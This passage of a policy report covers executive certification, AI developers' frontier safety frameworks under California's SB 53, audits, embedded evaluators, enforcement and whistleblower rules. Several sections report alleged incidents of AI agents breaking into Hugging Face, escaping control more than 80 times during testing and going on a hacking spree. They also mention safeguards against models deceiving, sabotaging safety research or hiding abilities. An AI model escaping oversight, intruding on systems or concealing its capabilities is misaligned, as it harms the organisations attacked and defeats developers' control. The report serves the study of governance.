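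Section 906 requires another certificate. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the false certification is wilful, the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million.

The statement about controls may matter most, because it obliges executives to find out what their staff know. Many executives ask the managers below them to sign similar statements, so a manager who is hiding a problem has to lie in writing. A similar rule for AI might require the chief executive to certify that the company has a working process for bringing alarming test results to her, and that the system card includes all the important ones.

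Anthropic's leaders already have these duties for its financial reports because the company is listed. Those who signed its prospectus also share the company's liability for material errors in it, unless they can show that they investigated properly. These duties don't extend to a system card that isn't part of a filing.

The evidence on certification is mixed. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the leaders of the largest listed companies to certify their accounts under oath, which let researchers test whether investors cared. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found no noticeable reaction in share prices. Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies and found that their shares rose when executives certified. Banks' accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge, so investors may have learned more from certification.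 That would be encouraging for AI, where outsiders know even less, but the result comes from a few dozen companies.

Share prices don't show whether executives behaved better. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Act, companies relied less on accounting adjustments to make their profits look better and more on real decisions, such as cutting research spending. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required reports on internal controls, so these changes can't be attributed to the signatures alone.

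### The UK Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers could avoid blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, is meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

The regulators list the senior jobs that the regime covers, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of compliance. A bank must check that its candidate is fit for the job and then usually get the regulators' approval. It also sends the regulators a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is in charge of, and keeps a map of how all the senior managers' responsibilities fit together. If no senior manager is responsible for the software that screens loan applicants, the bank should discover this while preparing these documents.

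If the bank then breaks a rule, the regulators look up who was in charge of that area. They can fine or ban that manager if they show that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. Legislators had planned to make managers prove their innocence, but dropped the idea before the regime began. A separate offence, for reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail, carries up to seven years in prison.

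In a 2020 evaluation, the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms may hesitate to tell their regulator that its rules don't work, and the survey recorded their opinions about behaviour rather than measuring it. Because the regime began for all British banks on the same day, researchers have no obvious group of similar banks to compare them with. The survey is better evidence that managers know what they are responsible for than that customers suffer less harm.

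Fines on individuals have been rare. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A later fine at TSB is a closer parallel for AI. The bank moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018 and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier was ready. A manager who relied on an AI vendor's assurances could be fined for the same reason.

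### Scapegoats, careful wording and officers without power

Personal accountability for executives has gained little support in AI policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation on frontier models, including risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators embedded in companies, but executive accountability is not among the five.

There is a good basic argument for holding executives personally accountable. When a company is fined, its shareholders pay, and the executive who took the risk may already have left with a bonus. An executive who could lose their career has a reason to ask awkward questions before a release.

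But the punishment may fall on the wrong person. HealthSouth, an American hospital company, overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive to stand trial over Sarbanes-Oxley certificates. Technical staff can face charges too. In 2023 the SEC sued Timothy Brown, head of security at the software company SolarWinds, over statements about its defences before a major hack. A judge dismissed most of the case and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years. Writing down each person's responsibilities in advance reduces this risk, provided the list includes the chief executive's.

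Requiring executives to sign disclosures could also make the disclosures vaguer. Accounting standards specify what counts as revenue, so a finance chief can't avoid trouble by leaving the figure out. No comparable standard specifies what a developer must promise in its frontier framework. Developers already have a legal reason to word their frameworks loosely, and an officer who had to certify that the company kept its promises would have a personal one. Certification would therefore work better for facts than for judgements. An officer can check, and a court can judge, a statement such as "This is a complete list of the dangerous-capability tests we ran on this model", but not "The remaining risk is acceptable".

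Good candidates might refuse a job that makes them answer for a company's disclosures. Linck, Netter and Yang (2009) found that directors' workload and legal risk rose after Sarbanes-Oxley, as did their pay and insurance costs. Companies still found directors, and British banks still find chief risk officers, but nobody knows how many people decided not to apply. Frontier developers can easily afford higher pay, but few people understand both the models and the risks.

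The most serious problem is making an officer answer for someone else's decision. If a law made the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group liable for an unsafe release, it would punish someone the chief executive can overrule. The British test would offer some protection, because it is based on what was reasonable for someone in that position. Holding whoever has the power to decide liable would be simpler. At OpenAI that is the chief executive, and at Anthropic it is the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

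A safety officer who cannot veto a release could still certify the facts that the company discloses. New York's cybersecurity rules are a useful model because they let executives sign an admission that their bank did not comply, instead of certifying that it did. If an AI law gave safety officers the same choice, an officer who disagreed with a release could tell the regulator without having to sign a false statement or resign.

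## How have AI companies responded to the duties?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote new documents for SB 53 and kept their older safety policies, while the other three revised or renamed what they already had. Since the law took effect, some of the companies' promises have become firmer and others harder to check.

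### New documents and revised ones

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to explain how it would comply with California's law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic describes it as its view of best practice, even where that differs from what the law requires.

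OpenAI (2026) made a similar split on 28 May, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. Its new Frontier Governance Framework covers its legal duties, while its older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The new framework includes smaller disasters because it uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework concerns harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

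A developer that keeps a voluntary policy separate from its SB 53 framework probably limits what the state can enforce. SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish under it, but may not cover promises made only in a voluntary policy. Anthropic wrote in December that the law would stop companies from abandoning their transparency practices "quietly". In 2026, Anthropic weakened its voluntary policy's promise to pause development. It published the change, but the law may not have required it to.

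Meta wrote the first version of its policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, to meet the Seoul commitments. In April 2026 it published a second version under a new title. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta described the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous". This is partly fair, since the new version adds loss of control as a risk and promises much fuller reports on each model.

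Google updated its existing policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, to version 3.1 in the same month. The policy cites Anthropic's compliance framework in a footnote, but it isn't clear whether Google treats the policy as its own framework under SB 53.

xAI also gave an existing policy a new name. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated two days before the law took effect, declares that it complies with SB 53 and keeps the numerical limits from a policy published that August. xAI replaced it six months later with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

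### How specific the promises are

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades all five companies' safety frameworks. A panel of seven outside experts assigned the grades, though not every expert graded every topic, and each could decide which evidence mattered most. For OpenAI and xAI, the evidence sheet lists policies from 2025, so those two grades aren't based on the documents the companies now use for SB 53.

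| Company | Current document | Example of a threshold | Main promise | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New compliance framework, beside a voluntary policy | Tiers of capability for each kind of risk | Test models against the tiers and apply safeguards | B- |
| OpenAI | New governance framework, beside a voluntary policy | Helping a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable | C+ (2025 policy) |
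| Google | Updated policy | "Critical capability levels" for misuse and for AI research | Review the safety case before releasing a model that reaches a level | C |
| Meta | Revised and renamed policy | Finding and exploiting software flaws that would take experts a month to find | Release a high-risk model only after safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" | C- |
| xAI | Renamed policy, since replaced | None in the June 2026 version | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable | D (2025 policy) |

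Outsiders could in principle test Meta's month-long standard by giving the model software with flaws that had taken experts a month to find. It is much harder to test whether a risk is "acceptable". OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgement is unavoidable when the tests are imperfect, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion.

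Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is unusually detailed about what the company will publish. Meta promises to report how much time and money it spent on tests, what access outside evaluators had, and any known reasons why the results might not hold in the real world. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators but doesn't clearly require the other details.

Meta is less firm about security. It makes an unqualified promise of protections against theft of a high-risk model's weights, but for a critical-risk model, which is more dangerous, it promises them only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta has also changed its policy for critical-risk models from stopping development to continuing with safeguards if the risk is acceptable.

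xAI's limits used to be the easiest to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* picks out xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. Under its December framework, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was extremely lenient. A model that lied in 499 of 1,000 test cases would have passed.

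The two numbers and the names of the tests do not appear in the June framework. The document does not explain their removal, although SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification for material changes. xAI may have published one elsewhere.

In the June framework, xAI also writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't define any tiers. The whole sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's framework, which came out a month earlier and does define them. The two companies may have used a common template. Readers can't tell from xAI's framework what the company has promised to review.

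### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the Preparedness Framework, then the company's main published framework.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

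OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

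The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, and that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him.

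Even if OpenAI's staff had always intended this interpretation, the public needed to know it before the release. A framework does little to hold a company to account if the company can add a condition when a model crosses the threshold. But a court might hesitate to fine a company for following a plausible reading of an unclear sentence. California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation.

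Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing on 10 August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. She wasn't accusing a particular company, but her remark suggests that even the legislators who oversee the law can't tell from companies' own documents whether the companies are complying.

A complaint like the Midas Project's would be harder to make against OpenAI's newer framework. The framework has three tiers of cyber capability but no list of the safeguards a model needs at each tier. OpenAI instead promises measures tailored to the model "as appropriate".

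### Who signed the EU Code of Practice

More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice when the Commission published its first list in August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed despite warning that the AI Act and the Code could slow European AI development. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The Commission warned that companies that did not sign might receive more requests for information.

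The Code seems to have influenced what the signatories wrote. Its safety chapter names four risks they must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to distort an election. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI cover manipulation in their frameworks, but Meta doesn't include it among its three main risks.

A company can cover a risk without having a way to measure it. OpenAI, for example, describes its work on manipulation as exploratory, sets no tiers for it, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

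Mistral signed the Code, but the public can learn little from that about whether it complies. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from the company and gave it an F on that topic. Mistral could still be complying, since it may have sent a framework only to the AI Office.

### Promising less

As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, SB 53 binds companies to promises they choose themselves. This gives them a reason to promise less.

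Suppose one laboratory promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, and a rival promises only "appropriate testing". If a third company then launches a better model, the rival can release its own model the next day, but the first laboratory has to wait, break the law, or change its framework and explain the change in public. The law has made the first laboratory's promise more burdensome, even though that promise was more useful to everyone else.

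xAI dropped its numerical limits and OpenAI loosened the link between its tiers and its safeguards, and both changes fit this account. But xAI also made one promise firmer. In December it wrote that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks found by a particular test, and in June it promised to proceed with development or release only if the risks were acceptable. Meta also added detailed reporting promises that a lawyer trying to minimise liability would not have suggested.

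Other causes could explain much of the weakening. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments before SB 53 took effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, leading developers retreated from their promises to pause, and some made the promise depend on what competitors do. Those developers seem to have been more worried about falling behind competitors than about enforcement by California's attorney general.

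Some of the detail may also have moved from the public frameworks to versions written for EU regulators. OpenAI describes its public framework as a summary of the one it maintains for the EU, and xAI could have defined its risk tiers in a version that only the AI Office receives. If so, European officials may have more information than before, even though Californians have less.

Companies have an incentive to promise less, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much it has changed their behaviour. A better test would compare the promises companies made binding with those they left voluntary, for the same risks and over several years.

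### One programme and one federal standard

Companies that face several similar laws can save work by writing one document for all of them. OpenAI uses its framework for both California and the EU. Anthropic plans to use its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and xAI borrowed the Code's terminology for its June version. This approach can spread the stricter rule to places that don't require it, as seems to have happened with manipulation, but it can also spread the EU practice of keeping the details confidential.

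Anthropic and OpenAI also want a single federal law. Anthropic's proposal would require large developers to publish a framework and system cards. It would also protect whistleblowers and make it illegal to lie about compliance. Anthropic already does most of this under SB 53, so the law would require little more of it and would bind its competitors nationwide.

OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on 2 June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI calls its broader strategy "reverse federalism", which means getting states to pass compatible laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. Calvin thinks this is ordinary federalism.

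CSIS sees a federal framework as a way to reduce the burden of complying with many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient" when models may help people make biological weapons. The two positions conflict only if the federal law, besides setting a minimum, stops states from adding stricter requirements such as the independent audits that Illinois required.

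xAI took California to court instead. On 29 December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, the training-data law, arguing that the law would destroy its trade secrets (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) describes the complaint). The next day it published a disclosure under the same law. In it, xAI wrote that it had trained its models on "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" (fragments of text) from public internet data, third parties, users, contractors and its own systems. It named no dataset and no supplier. Very little of that would help a competitor, and very little would help anyone else.

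### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It had fought SB 1047 and hadn't supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It had since supported the stronger laws in New York and Illinois.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. California's legislative session was almost over, so it wasn't clear whether the changes could pass in time.

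One explanation is that OpenAI had learned from experience. A month earlier, its models had broken into Hugging Face before they were released, and SB 53 hadn't required a report of the break-in. The request addresses that gap, and Calvin welcomed it because many legislators are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it.

The other explanation is that stricter rules would help OpenAI against smaller rivals. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems. He said the extra staff and monitoring technology the rules would require could create a regulatory "moat", but added that the protections might be necessary anyway. A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage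 teams often cannot".

The strength of the moat argument depends on which developers the amendment would cover. If the new duties applied only to large developers, as SB 53's heaviest duties do, most start-ups would escape them, and the rivals most likely to suffer would be companies just above the revenue threshold. The argument would be much stronger if California applied the monitoring duty to every frontier developer.

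The request was also narrow. It closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion but doesn't cover a model that deceives its own developer without attacking anyone else. OpenAI was asking for a rule against the kind of accident it had just had and was already paying to prevent. The rule could still be a good one, but legislators shouldn't assume it would fill every gap in SB 53.

### What compliance costs

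OpenAI has said that stronger security for training and testing its models required "substantial engineering work", used a lot of computing power and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure. This work is mainly meant to prevent accidents, and a responsible developer would have to do it even without a disclosure law. Writing a framework and a transparency report must cost far less, especially for a company that already published similar documents, but no large developer appears to have released an estimate.

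Compliance takes up a larger share of revenue at a smaller company. If a developer needed ten full-time specialists at $500,000 each, compliance would cost roughly $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company that has just reached SB 53's threshold of $500 million, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Both could afford it, but it would be a noticeable expense for the smaller company.

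In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated compliance costs for high-risk systems such as the credit-screening product in the earlier example. It assumed that an average system costs about €170,000. The vendor would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, which together make up roughly 5% to 9% of the system's cost. The customer would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

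Those figures assume that the vendor already has a quality-management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. A study for the Commission estimated that building one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which is more than the price of the product. A vendor with 20 products could spread that cost across them, at about €10,000 to €17,000 each, but a start-up with one product would have to recover it all from that product. The estimates predate the final Act and the simpler rules for smaller companies, so the exact amounts are less reliable than the finding that the burden is heavier for companies with few products.

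## Who checks that the disclosures are true?

Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework that before it releases any new model, outside experts will test whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. An outsider could check whether the developer published the promise (publication), whether the experts tested the latest model (compliance), and whether the tests were good enough to catch a dangerous model (adequacy). A developer can pass the first two checks and still use tests that would miss a dangerous model.

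Anyone can check whether a company has published a disclosure by visiting its website. Checking whether the company does what the disclosure says is harder because the evidence is inside the company. Judging whether its measures are adequate also takes expertise, and experts often disagree.

| Who is checking | Publication | Compliance | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public readers | Yes | Rarely | Only on paper |
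| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evaluators working inside companies | Not their main job | Within limits agreed with the company | Within the same limits |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes, including by testing the model |
| State attorneys general | Yes | Yes, once they suspect something | Not under the frontier laws |
| Whistleblowers | Rarely needed | Yes, if they know and are willing to report | They can warn of a danger |

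Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues view the law more favorably, but they also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's objection seems right, because no official routinely inspects developers that aren't already under suspicion.

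### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that will require a routine check. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the duty begins.

The auditor must be competent to do the work and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm that hires such experts could qualify. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's result.

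But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another one next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually picked and paid their own auditors, and many auditors falsely reported pollution just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check their work. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Illinois adopted none of these changes. The experiment made them all at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

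Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
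- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority to carry out the framework
- the audit's methods, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can redact that version too. Another clause protects any unredacted copies officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

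The statute also limits the audit to one section, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, describes the audit more broadly, as covering the developer's obligations under the act.

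### How a weak framework can pass

The auditor compares what a developer does with what it promised. If one developer promises ten tests for each model and runs nine, the auditor may have to report a deviation. If another writes that it "may" consult outside experts and never does, it has complied. Someone who read only the audit summaries could easily conclude that the second developer was safer.

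*Show Your Work* (2026), a commentary from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the Illinois law but concedes that nobody can meaningfully audit such vague commitments. It urges other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework. New York's original RAISE Act would have partly done this by barring developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The state later dropped both that rule and an audit requirement, partly because of heavy industry influence, according to the center.

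The technology trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois bill. They argued that an audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill.

The center replies that the industry has until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will create demand for auditors and methods. It also points out that checking a company against its own promises doesn't require agreement on what makes a model safe. This answers the objection about safety standards fairly well, but only because the audit covers so little. The shortage of auditors matters less than it would in most industries, since only a handful of large frontier developers need to be audited. The objection about methods is stronger, because the law requires auditors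 to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and nobody has yet written any for frontier AI frameworks. The center suggests that the state's emergency agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have voluntarily given outsiders internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff now had access like that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have this access, along with company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people, so it wants evaluators to see that information and publish conclusions about the risks.

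In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. The companies' statements describe these terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
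| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto them | Each assessor publishes independently |
| Company's control over reports | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR look more generous, but its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and narrower publication rights. At OpenAI, much depends on how broadly the company and each assessor define the scope. OpenAI had already limited the dates and questions that METR and Redwood Research could examine after the Hugging Face intrusion.

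The right to redact can matter a great deal. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

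That is a reasonable motive, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could make the risk worse. But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement, and METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. That is broader than the "narrow" power Anthropic described in October, though separate terms may have applied.

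METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, which they usually don't when a company edits its own system card.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. The Illinois rule on auditors bans only financial interests, so it wouldn't exclude such a person, but the auditor would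 have to disclose the conflict.

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but the point about authority still holds. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The law gives bank examiners their access, so a bank can't end it after a bad report, but Anthropic could end METR's.

Even so, embedded evaluators can learn things that few outsiders could. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A reader could not learn this from a framework that promises "robust monitoring".

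### Penalties and false statements

Under the frontier laws, state officials can fine a large developer that fails to publish a required document, doesn't report a critical safety incident, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement. Illinois can also fine a developer for skipping the audit.

| Law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
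| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The EU could fine a company with annual revenue of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion. The Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026, but it doesn't appear to have fined a developer of general-purpose models yet.

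In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. California also leaves enforcement of SB 53 to its attorney general.

The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to the required documents, so a blog post or an interview could break the law. The law also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The good-faith exception would probably protect a company that honestly misjudged its model, but it would be much less likely to protect one whose staff had already reported the opposite of what the company said.

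General consumer-protection law can also cover a safety promise in a voluntary policy, which SB 53's duty to follow a framework may not cover. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, penalties for 400 customers could reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation.

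### Enforcement so far

Officials have acted mostly against OpenAI and mostly under these older laws. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe and played down its errors, and wants Altman held personally liable. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

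Enforcement over frontier risks began more slowly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, never confirmed an investigation into the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The AI Office in Brussels sent its first formal requests for information in August.

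On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

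According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public learned that figure from the lawsuit, not from a transparency report or an incident summary. Most of these events may have been minor, and it isn't clear how OpenAI defined a loss of control.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

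The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta's lawyers could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets them sue over breaches of other laws. The nuisance claim also lets them argue that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, an argument SB 53 mostly doesn't allow. California doesn't appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 itself against any company.

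### Whistleblowers

An employee may know long before an auditor or a prosecutor does that a developer skipped a test. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a violation of that state's act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Both acts protect reports to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not leaks to newspapers, and the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information.

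Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update an employee who files a report every month on the investigation, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. Illinois employees can also call the attorney general's workplace hotline.

The main criticism of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. Illinois copied the narrower definition.

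Suppose an engineer who maintains a developer's computers notices that someone has deleted the results of an alarming test. Assessing risk isn't part of her job, so SB 53's special protection probably doesn't cover her. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities, and she could use it if the company had lied about the test. Her position would be weaker if the model was dangerous but the company had broken no law.

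The EU protects a wider group, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. They can go to the press in some circumstances, for example if the authorities fail to act on their report in time.

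## Can disclosures become routine, comparable metrics?

A governance metric is a figure about risk management, defined so that people can compare it between companies or over time. Few AI laws produce such figures. Most require companies to describe their practices in prose, so anyone comparing two developers has to read both documents and make a judgement.

### What a metric needs

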